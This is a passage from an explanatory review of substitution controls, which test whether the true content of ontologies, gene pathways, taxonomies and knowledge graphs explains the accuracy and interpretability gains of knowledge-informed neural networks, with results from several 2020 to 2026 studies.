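CANON, a classifier for medical records published in 2026, shows why the two benefits of an ontology need separate tests. In *Utilizing Concept Ontologies for Designing Neural Network-Based Classifiers*, Szwed, Bazan and colleagues used a hierarchy of medical concepts to organise each patient's measurements, and combined it with a set of specialised subnetworks. They tested CANON on 142 measurements from each of 848 patients with a form of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, and on 593 measurements from each of 200 patients examined for narrowed coronary arteries.

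CANON had the highest average ROC-AUC in both groups, at 0.943 and 0.948. It was significantly better than four other methods, including two neural networks designed for tabular data. Its advantage over random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, was significant in only one of four comparisons, where it beat random forests by 0.124 on the coronary patients. Each test set in the eight-fold cross-validation contained only 25 of the 200 patients, so the size of that advantage is uncertain.

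Szwed and colleagues then removed parts of the network to see what each contributed. Grouping the measurements into concepts improved predictions for the coronary patients, as did a component that transforms each measurement before the network combines them. The "directional fusion" mechanism, which combines information inside the network, did not improve predictions, but the researchers kept it because they consider it useful for interpretation.

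That may be a reasonable choice, but the experiment does not test it. Removing a component shows whether accuracy depends on it, not whether it gives doctors a true account of a prediction. The gain from grouping also does not show that a unit for a medical concept represents that concept, since grouping related measurements could simply make a small dataset easier to learn from. One could test CANON's explanations by changing the measurements behind a concept that it presents as decisive for a patient, and checking whether the prediction changes more than when the measurements behind other concepts are changed.

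## Replacing the true knowledge with random or altered knowledge

Grouping measurements in CANON may have improved predictions because the medical concepts are right, or because almost any grouping would have helped. A substitution control can separate these explanations. The researcher replaces the true knowledge with false knowledge of the same form, keeps the rest of the method the same and trains the network again.

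### What each outcome would mean

Suppose a taxonomy groups maple with oak as trees and shark with salmon as fish. A shuffled version groups maple with shark and oak with salmon. Both have two groups of two classes, so the loss has the same form and only the group members differ. In a network built from pathways, the researcher keeps the number of links and changes which genes they connect.

The control also needs a network trained without any knowledge. Suppose that this network classifies 70% of photographs correctly:

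| No knowledge | True knowledge | False knowledge | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 70% | The gain depends on the content of the knowledge |
| 70% | 75% | 75% | False knowledge of the same form is enough for the gain |
| 70% | 70% | 65% | False knowledge does harm, and true knowledge brings no gain |

Someone who compared only true and false knowledge would see the same five-point lead in the top and bottom rows, and could mistake harm from the false knowledge for a benefit from the true knowledge.

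Equal accuracy doesn't make a network with randomized knowledge as interpretable as one with the true knowledge. If a node keeps the name "DNA repair" after random genes replace its inputs, the name is wrong however accurate the network is. But equal accuracy does mean that a network's accuracy is no evidence that its node names are correct.

The timing of the swap also determines what it tests. Swapping before training tests whether the network learns better from true knowledge, while swapping after training, with the weights frozen, tests whether the trained network depends on that knowledge. A network might do well with random links if it can adapt to them during training, yet fail if the researcher scrambles its links afterwards.

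### Random pathways in 15 networks

Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, applied the control to 15 published networks that use pathway databases, including P-NET. They suspected that pathways help only by making a network sparse, meaning that most possible links are missing.

For most of these networks, a mask of zeros and ones records which genes belong to which pathway. If aᵢⱼ is the entry for gene i and pathway j, that pathway contains

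dⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ

genes. The randomisation redistributes the ones but keeps every dⱼ, so a pathway of 50 genes becomes a set of 50 random genes.

This rule doesn't fix the number of pathways per gene. In PASNet, a network that predicts whether patients survive for a long or short time, a gene belongs to 6.5 pathways on average but the median is 4, because a few genes belong to very many. After the shuffle, every gene has the same expected number, 6.5. The shuffle therefore removes the differences in connectivity between genes as well as the biological information. Losing those differences could matter, because Esser-Skala and Fortelny had found that well-connected nodes in P-NET get high importance scores even with meaningless labels. It might even help the random networks and hide a small benefit of the true pathways.

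For each network, Caranzano and colleagues split the samples at random into 80% training and 20% test data, and did this 20 times. These are some of the average scores:

| Network | Measure | True pathways | Random pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | ROC-AUC | 0.899 | 0.896 |
| PINNet | ROC-AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| PASNet | ROC-AUC | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| Cox-PASNet | C-index | 0.672 | 0.672 |
| PathDNN | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |
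| MPVNN | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |
| DeepKEGG | ROC-AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |

The C-index is the probability that a network puts two patients in the right order of survival, and R² is the share of the variation the network explains. The P-NET row is for random links between genes and pathways. Randomising the links among pathways as well gave 0.892. The random version was significantly better for PathDNN, MPVNN and DeepKEGG, and there was no significant difference for the other 12 networks.

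The result doesn't seem to depend on the particular randomisation used. For five of the networks, Caranzano and colleagues made 30 randomisations, and the original one was typical of them. They also gave the random networks the settings that suited the true pathways, which should have put those networks at a disadvantage.

The three wins for random pathways are less impressive. In PathDNN, random pathways lead by only 0.005. In DeepKEGG, their lead comes mostly from bladder cancer, where they raised the ROC-AUC from 0.951 to 0.973, while scores for the other five cancers barely changed. MPVNN uses a single pathway, and its results varied widely. Random links raised its C-index from 0.651 to 0.746 for colorectal cancer but lowered it from 0.710 to 0.598 for liver cancer.

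### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The lack of a significant difference between two networks does not show that they perform equally well. PASNet's ROC-AUC had a standard deviation of 0.067 across the 20 splits, so the test could miss a real advantage of 0.01 or 0.02. To argue for equality, a researcher would choose a margin in advance, such as 0.01, and check that the plausible range for the difference lies within it. Caranzano and colleagues tested only for differences. The 20 splits also reuse the same patients, so they provide less independent evidence than 20 separate datasets would.

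Still, the results across all 15 networks make a sizeable benefit from true pathways unlikely. The average score was higher with true pathways for four networks, higher with random pathways for seven, and tied for two. For the other two, the result depended on which links were random. Some individual comparisons are also precise. For example, Cox-PASNet scored 0.672 with both true and random pathways, and the standard deviation was only 0.002.

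The tie has a simpler explanation for PINNet, which detects Alzheimer's disease. PINNet has a fully connected part beside its pathway layer, so information from any gene can bypass the pathways. The pathway layer has 7,095 links for 8,922 genes, so many genes have no pathway link. PINNet might score 0.974 with almost any links in that layer.

The comparison can't fully support the paper's title, because the true and random networks are equally sparse. To test whether sparsity itself matters, Caranzano and colleagues gave five networks random links and varied the share of missing links from 60% to 99%. The sparsity level of the real pathways did no better than the best random level, and it did significantly worse in two networks. But they picked the best level by its results on the test data, which favours levels that did well by chance.

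### Whether random pathways are as interpretable

Caranzano and colleagues also conclude that true pathways gave no clear advantage in interpretability. They compared the importance of input features in four networks:

- In PINNet, genes already linked to Alzheimer's disease contributed significantly more than other genes, with both true and random pathways.
- In DeepKEGG, the 100 most important features included 21 tumour-related ones with true pathways and 20 with random ones.
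- In PASNet and BINN (a network for protein data), the rankings from the two versions had correlations of 0.4 and 0.56.

These results undermine the argument, often made by developers, that well-known disease genes among a pathway network's most important genes support its biological design. Networks with random pathways find such genes too, because they receive the same gene measurements, and a gene that differs between patients and healthy people is useful however the network groups it.

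The comparison doesn't test the named hidden nodes, which are supposed to make these networks different. A random network can rank genes sensibly even when its "DNA repair" node receives genes unrelated to DNA repair. Caranzano and colleagues left PathCNN, which predicts survival from images built out of pathways, out of the comparison because its explanations name whole pathways, and after randomisation those names no longer refer to real ones. Yet its ROC-AUC was 0.745 with true pathways and 0.746 with random ones, so its accuracy doesn't indicate whether a pathway explanation is meaningful.

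The feature rankings also need a baseline. If a fifth of DeepKEGG's features were tumour-related, 100 features drawn at random would include about 20 of them. A correlation of 0.4 is hard to judge without knowing how strongly the rankings from two networks with true pathways correlate after training from different random starts. If that correlation is also 0.4, the true pathways hardly affect the ranking, but if it is 0.9, they affect it a great deal, even though accuracy stays the same.

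### Whether the data could reveal a benefit

True pathways might fail to help because the datasets are too small. In *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025), some of whom developed P-NET, studied when it can detect a signal at all.

Their simulated datasets had 100 genes and two classes of patients. Some genes carried a *linear* signal, meaning their averages differed between the classes. They set the strength of this signal with an odds ratio. If 10% of the patients in one class have a mutation, an odds ratio of 2 gives about 18% in the other. Other genes carried a *nonlinear* signal. Their averages were the same in both classes, but their values tended to rise and fall together in only one class, so none of these genes was informative alone.

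With 10,000 patients, P-NET could learn from the nonlinear signal. For continuous data without any linear signal, its area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.50, the level of guessing, to 0.88 as the correlation between the genes rose from 0 to 0.8. With 1,000 patients, stronger correlations improved performance in only one setting. P-NET also used the nonlinear signal less when an easier one was available. With 10,000 patients and a correlation of 0.5, it recovered 80% of the genes that had only a nonlinear signal, but only 60% when other genes had an odds ratio of 10.

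The simulations don't compare true pathways with random ones, but they suggest why the two might perform equally well. Pathways should help most when the answer depends on combinations of related genes. If a network learns mainly from individual genes, almost any wiring that connects those genes to the output will work. Thirteen of the 15 networks in the study by Caranzano and colleagues had datasets with no more than about 1,200 samples. PathDNN, which predicts drug sensitivity, limits this explanation because random pathways still did slightly better with nearly 199,000 samples.

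Miller and colleagues also tested P-NET on real prostate cancer data and found that gene rankings can change while accuracy doesn't. When they added inherited mutations to the tumour mutations, predictions of metastasis did not improve, but the gene BRCA2 rose from 388th to 78th of 4,854 genes. Inherited BRCA2 mutations are a known risk for metastatic disease, so they regard the new ranking as a better interpretation. That may be true of BRCA2, but one expected gene is weak evidence for the whole ranking. The improvement also came from adding data, since the pathways stayed the same.

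### Adding false links to true ones

A researcher can also mix some errors into the true knowledge, instead of replacing all of it, and see whether training removes the errors. Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues did this in *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning* (2026), using LEMBAS, a network that simulates how signals travel inside a cell. Each of its internal links stands for a known interaction between molecules.

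The researchers added 100 random links to the known ones while preserving how connected the molecules were, and trained 50 such networks for each setting. Two datasets came from macrophages, a type of immune cell. LEMBAS itself generated a third, artificial dataset, so the researchers could be certain that every added link was false.

Training included an L2 penalty, proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The penalty keeps shrinking every weight, so a link stays strong only if it helps the network fit the data. With a strong enough penalty, training weakened the random links more than the known ones in all three datasets. This matters for interpretation because a link's weight was generally a good guide to how much removing the link changed the outputs.

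This is better evidence for the content of biological knowledge than a tie in accuracy. The two results are compatible because false links in LEMBAS compete with true ones, and the network can do without them. A fully randomised network has no true links, so training has to use false ones.

But the random links may fare worse simply because the known links already form routes from the inputs to the outputs, so the network can work without extra ones. One could test this by starting with a fully random network of the same shape and adding 100 true links. If the true links survived, their content would be the more likely reason. Nordenstorm and colleagues consider passing their test necessary but not sufficient for trusting such a network.

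### A true and a shuffled taxonomy of birds

The true knowledge clearly worked better than the replacement in *What Drives Hierarchy-Aware Image Retrieval?* (Shi, 2026), a study of bird photographs. It used the NABirds collection, whose taxonomy has 555 narrow classes, 404 parent groups and 22 supergroups. For a given photograph, the system ranks all the others by distance, and a good ranking puts related birds near the top.

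Shi counted a match at the parent level only if it had the same parent but a different narrow class, and at the supergroup level only if it had the same supergroup but a different parent. A network that only clusters each narrow class tightly therefore gets no credit at the higher levels, which avoids the weakness of silhouette scores. The measure is mean average precision. If a photograph's two correct matches rank first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/4 at the second, so its average precision is 0.75.

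The shuffled taxonomy kept the sizes of all the groups. No class kept its true parent, although 15 parent groups had to stay in their true supergroup because of the size constraints. The test photographs came from classes and parent groups that were absent from training:

| Knowledge in training | Same class | Same parent | Same supergroup | Mean of the two higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes only | 0.672 | 0.190 | 0.423 | 0.307 |
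| Classes and parents | 0.618 | 0.244 | 0.441 | 0.342 |
| Full true taxonomy | 0.546 | 0.241 | 0.539 | 0.390 |
| Full shuffled taxonomy | 0.587 | 0.156 | 0.288 | 0.222 |

The true taxonomy beat the shuffled one by 0.168 in the last column. About half of this gap arose because the shuffled taxonomy lowered the score by 0.085 compared with training on classes alone. The true taxonomy raised it by 0.083, which is still substantial, and scored higher in all three training runs.

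However, the true taxonomy was also the standard for evaluation, so the result confirms only that the taxonomy's content reached the representation and extended to unfamiliar birds. Similarity judgements by birdwatchers who never saw the taxonomy would be a more independent test.

The control has other limits. Shi kept DINOv2 frozen and trained only a small network that turns its 768 output numbers into 32, so the taxonomy changed nothing in DINOv2's own layers. Shi also tried only one shuffle. Shi used development data to choose how long to train each network, and the one with the true taxonomy trained for 119 passes through the data, while the one with the shuffled taxonomy trained for only 2. More training on false groups might well have made the shuffled version worse, but Shi didn't test this.

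### The choice of loss and geometry

A taxonomy's effect depends on more than its content. In a separate experiment with the true taxonomy, Shi compared two losses and two kinds of space, training a network with each combination for 100 passes from the same starting weights and with the same order of photographs.

The regression loss sets a target distance for each pair of photographs: 0.2 for the same class, 0.5 for the same parent, 0.8 for the same supergroup and 1 for anything else. The contrastive loss only requires related photographs to be closer together than unrelated ones. Shi applied both losses in ordinary Euclidean space and in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. Many researchers favour hyperbolic space for taxonomies because the number of branches in a tree can grow in the same way.

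| Loss | Space | CUB birds | NABirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Euclidean | 0.531 | 0.341 |
| Regression | Hyperbolic | 0.542 | 0.343 |
| Contrastive | Euclidean | 0.580 | 0.388 |
| Contrastive | Hyperbolic | 0.583 | 0.387 |

These scores are again means of the two higher levels, and CUB is a second collection of bird photographs. Changing the loss raised the mean by 0.041 to 0.049, while changing the space shifted it by at most 0.010. On NABirds, increasing the curvature of the hyperbolic space slightly lowered the score. The comparison covers only the settings Shi chose for each space, so a better-tuned hyperbolic network might score higher.

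With identical knowledge, the loss changed the NABirds score by more than half as much as the full taxonomy did in the other experiment. This effect is large enough to matter for substitution controls, because when a method uses both a new taxonomy and a new loss, much of the improvement could come from the loss.

### Older results with text

Similar controls had already produced awkward results for language models. *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied models such as BERT, which were small by later standards. The methods it tested look up the people, places or things mentioned in a sentence and add matching facts from a knowledge graph during fine-tuning, the final stage of training on a particular task.

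Fu and colleagues replaced each matching fact with a random one from the same graph. Across 12 datasets, models did about as well with random facts as with matching ones. For example, on Open Entity, a task of naming the type of thing a phrase refers to, ERNIE reached an F1 score of 75.33 with matching facts, 75.37 with random facts, and 75.07 with random numbers in place of facts. A published score for BERT without added knowledge was 73.56.

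ERNIE's lead over BERT may still come partly from knowledge, because ERNIE had also used a knowledge graph in its earlier general training, which the experiment left unchanged. The results show that matching facts added little during fine-tuning, where they were supposed to help.

Fu and colleagues suspected that the graphs contained too much irrelevant detail, so they tried short conceptual facts from Wikidata and WordNet, such as that Grumpy Cat is a cat and a cat is an animal. On FewRel, where a model identifies the relation between two things in a sentence, BERT without added knowledge had an F1 score of 84.89. Matching concepts raised the score to 87.34, while random ones lowered it to 83.43. On Open Entity, though, matching concepts led by only 0.38.

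Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, altered the knowledge after training instead. Their question-answering models combined BERT with facts from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge. They froze the models and changed the whole graph, for example by swapping relations between facts or deleting all but ten facts. They also trained a program to choose false relations that kept the model's accuracy high. The table gives the accuracy of one of the models, MHGRN:

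| Graph | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (a separate model) | 62.00% | 53.41% |
| Original | 68.00% | 57.21% |
| Relations swapped | 67.30% | 53.42% |
| All but ten facts deleted | 67.60% | 51.00% |
| False relations chosen by the program | 67.70% | 55.52% |

On OpenBookQA, accuracy hardly changed even when almost no facts were left. Raman and colleagues also set the output of the part that reads the graph to zero, and the model still reached 66.40%. Most of its advantage over the model without a graph therefore didn't depend on using the graph's facts while answering questions. On CommonsenseQA, the model did depend on the graph, since simple changes to it removed the whole advantage. The program's false relations preserved about half of the advantage, but the program had searched specifically for changes that would preserve it.

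Raman and colleagues then asked three people to judge the model's explanations for questions it had answered correctly. Each explanation was the chain of facts to which the model gave the most attention. The raters scored each chain from 0 to 1 for *readability* (whether it made sense) and *usability* (whether it was relevant to the question and answer).

| Questions and graph | Readability | Usability |
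|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, original | 0.360 | 0.081 |
| CommonsenseQA, altered | 0.353 | 0.115 |
| OpenBookQA, original | 0.357 | 0.111 |
| OpenBookQA, altered | 0.199 | 0.100 |

The raters found few chains relevant, even with the original graph. The study was small and the raters agreed with each other only slightly, so the differences between the graphs may not mean much. Still, the low scores for the original graph count against the expectation that true knowledge produces good explanations. The ratings measure only whether an explanation is plausible, not whether the answer depended on it.

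### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different things. In Shi's bird study, true knowledge had a large lead in agreement with the knowledge itself, whereas the pathway and text studies measured performance on separate tasks. Finding photographs of the same class is closer to such a task, and there the true taxonomy scored 0.546 and the shuffled one 0.587. Training lengths differed, so these scores are a poor basis for ranking the two, but they give no sign that the true content helped. The bird study is therefore more consistent with the pathway results than it appears from its headline figure.

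Whether the knowledge is true also seems to matter more when it bears directly on the task. On FewRel, knowing that one name refers to a person and the other to a city rules out many relations between them. CommonsenseQA's questions were built from ConceptNet, which probably explains why scrambling that graph hurt performance a lot there but only a little on OpenBookQA.

Poor-quality knowledge may explain the weak results with pathways, as Caranzano and colleagues suggest. Pathway databases omit many genes and don't show how a pathway changes during disease. Missing entries may be a worse problem than false ones, because training can weaken a false link, as it did in LEMBAS, but can't add a link that the mask excludes. Poor quality can't explain all the weak results, though, since the accurate bird taxonomy also made it harder to find birds of the same class.

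These differences explain the conflicting results on performance fairly well, but they don't show whether true knowledge makes hidden nodes more meaningful. None of the pathway experiments compared the hidden nodes of true and random networks with measurements of what the nodes are named after. The simulated plants that Kontolati and colleagues used would allow this comparison, because the true amounts of sucrose and the other substances are known. One could train the same network with random links and check whether its "sucrose" node still tracks sucrose. If the correlation of 0.93 disappeared while the predictions stayed accurate, the true links would have made the node more meaningful without improving the network's predictions.
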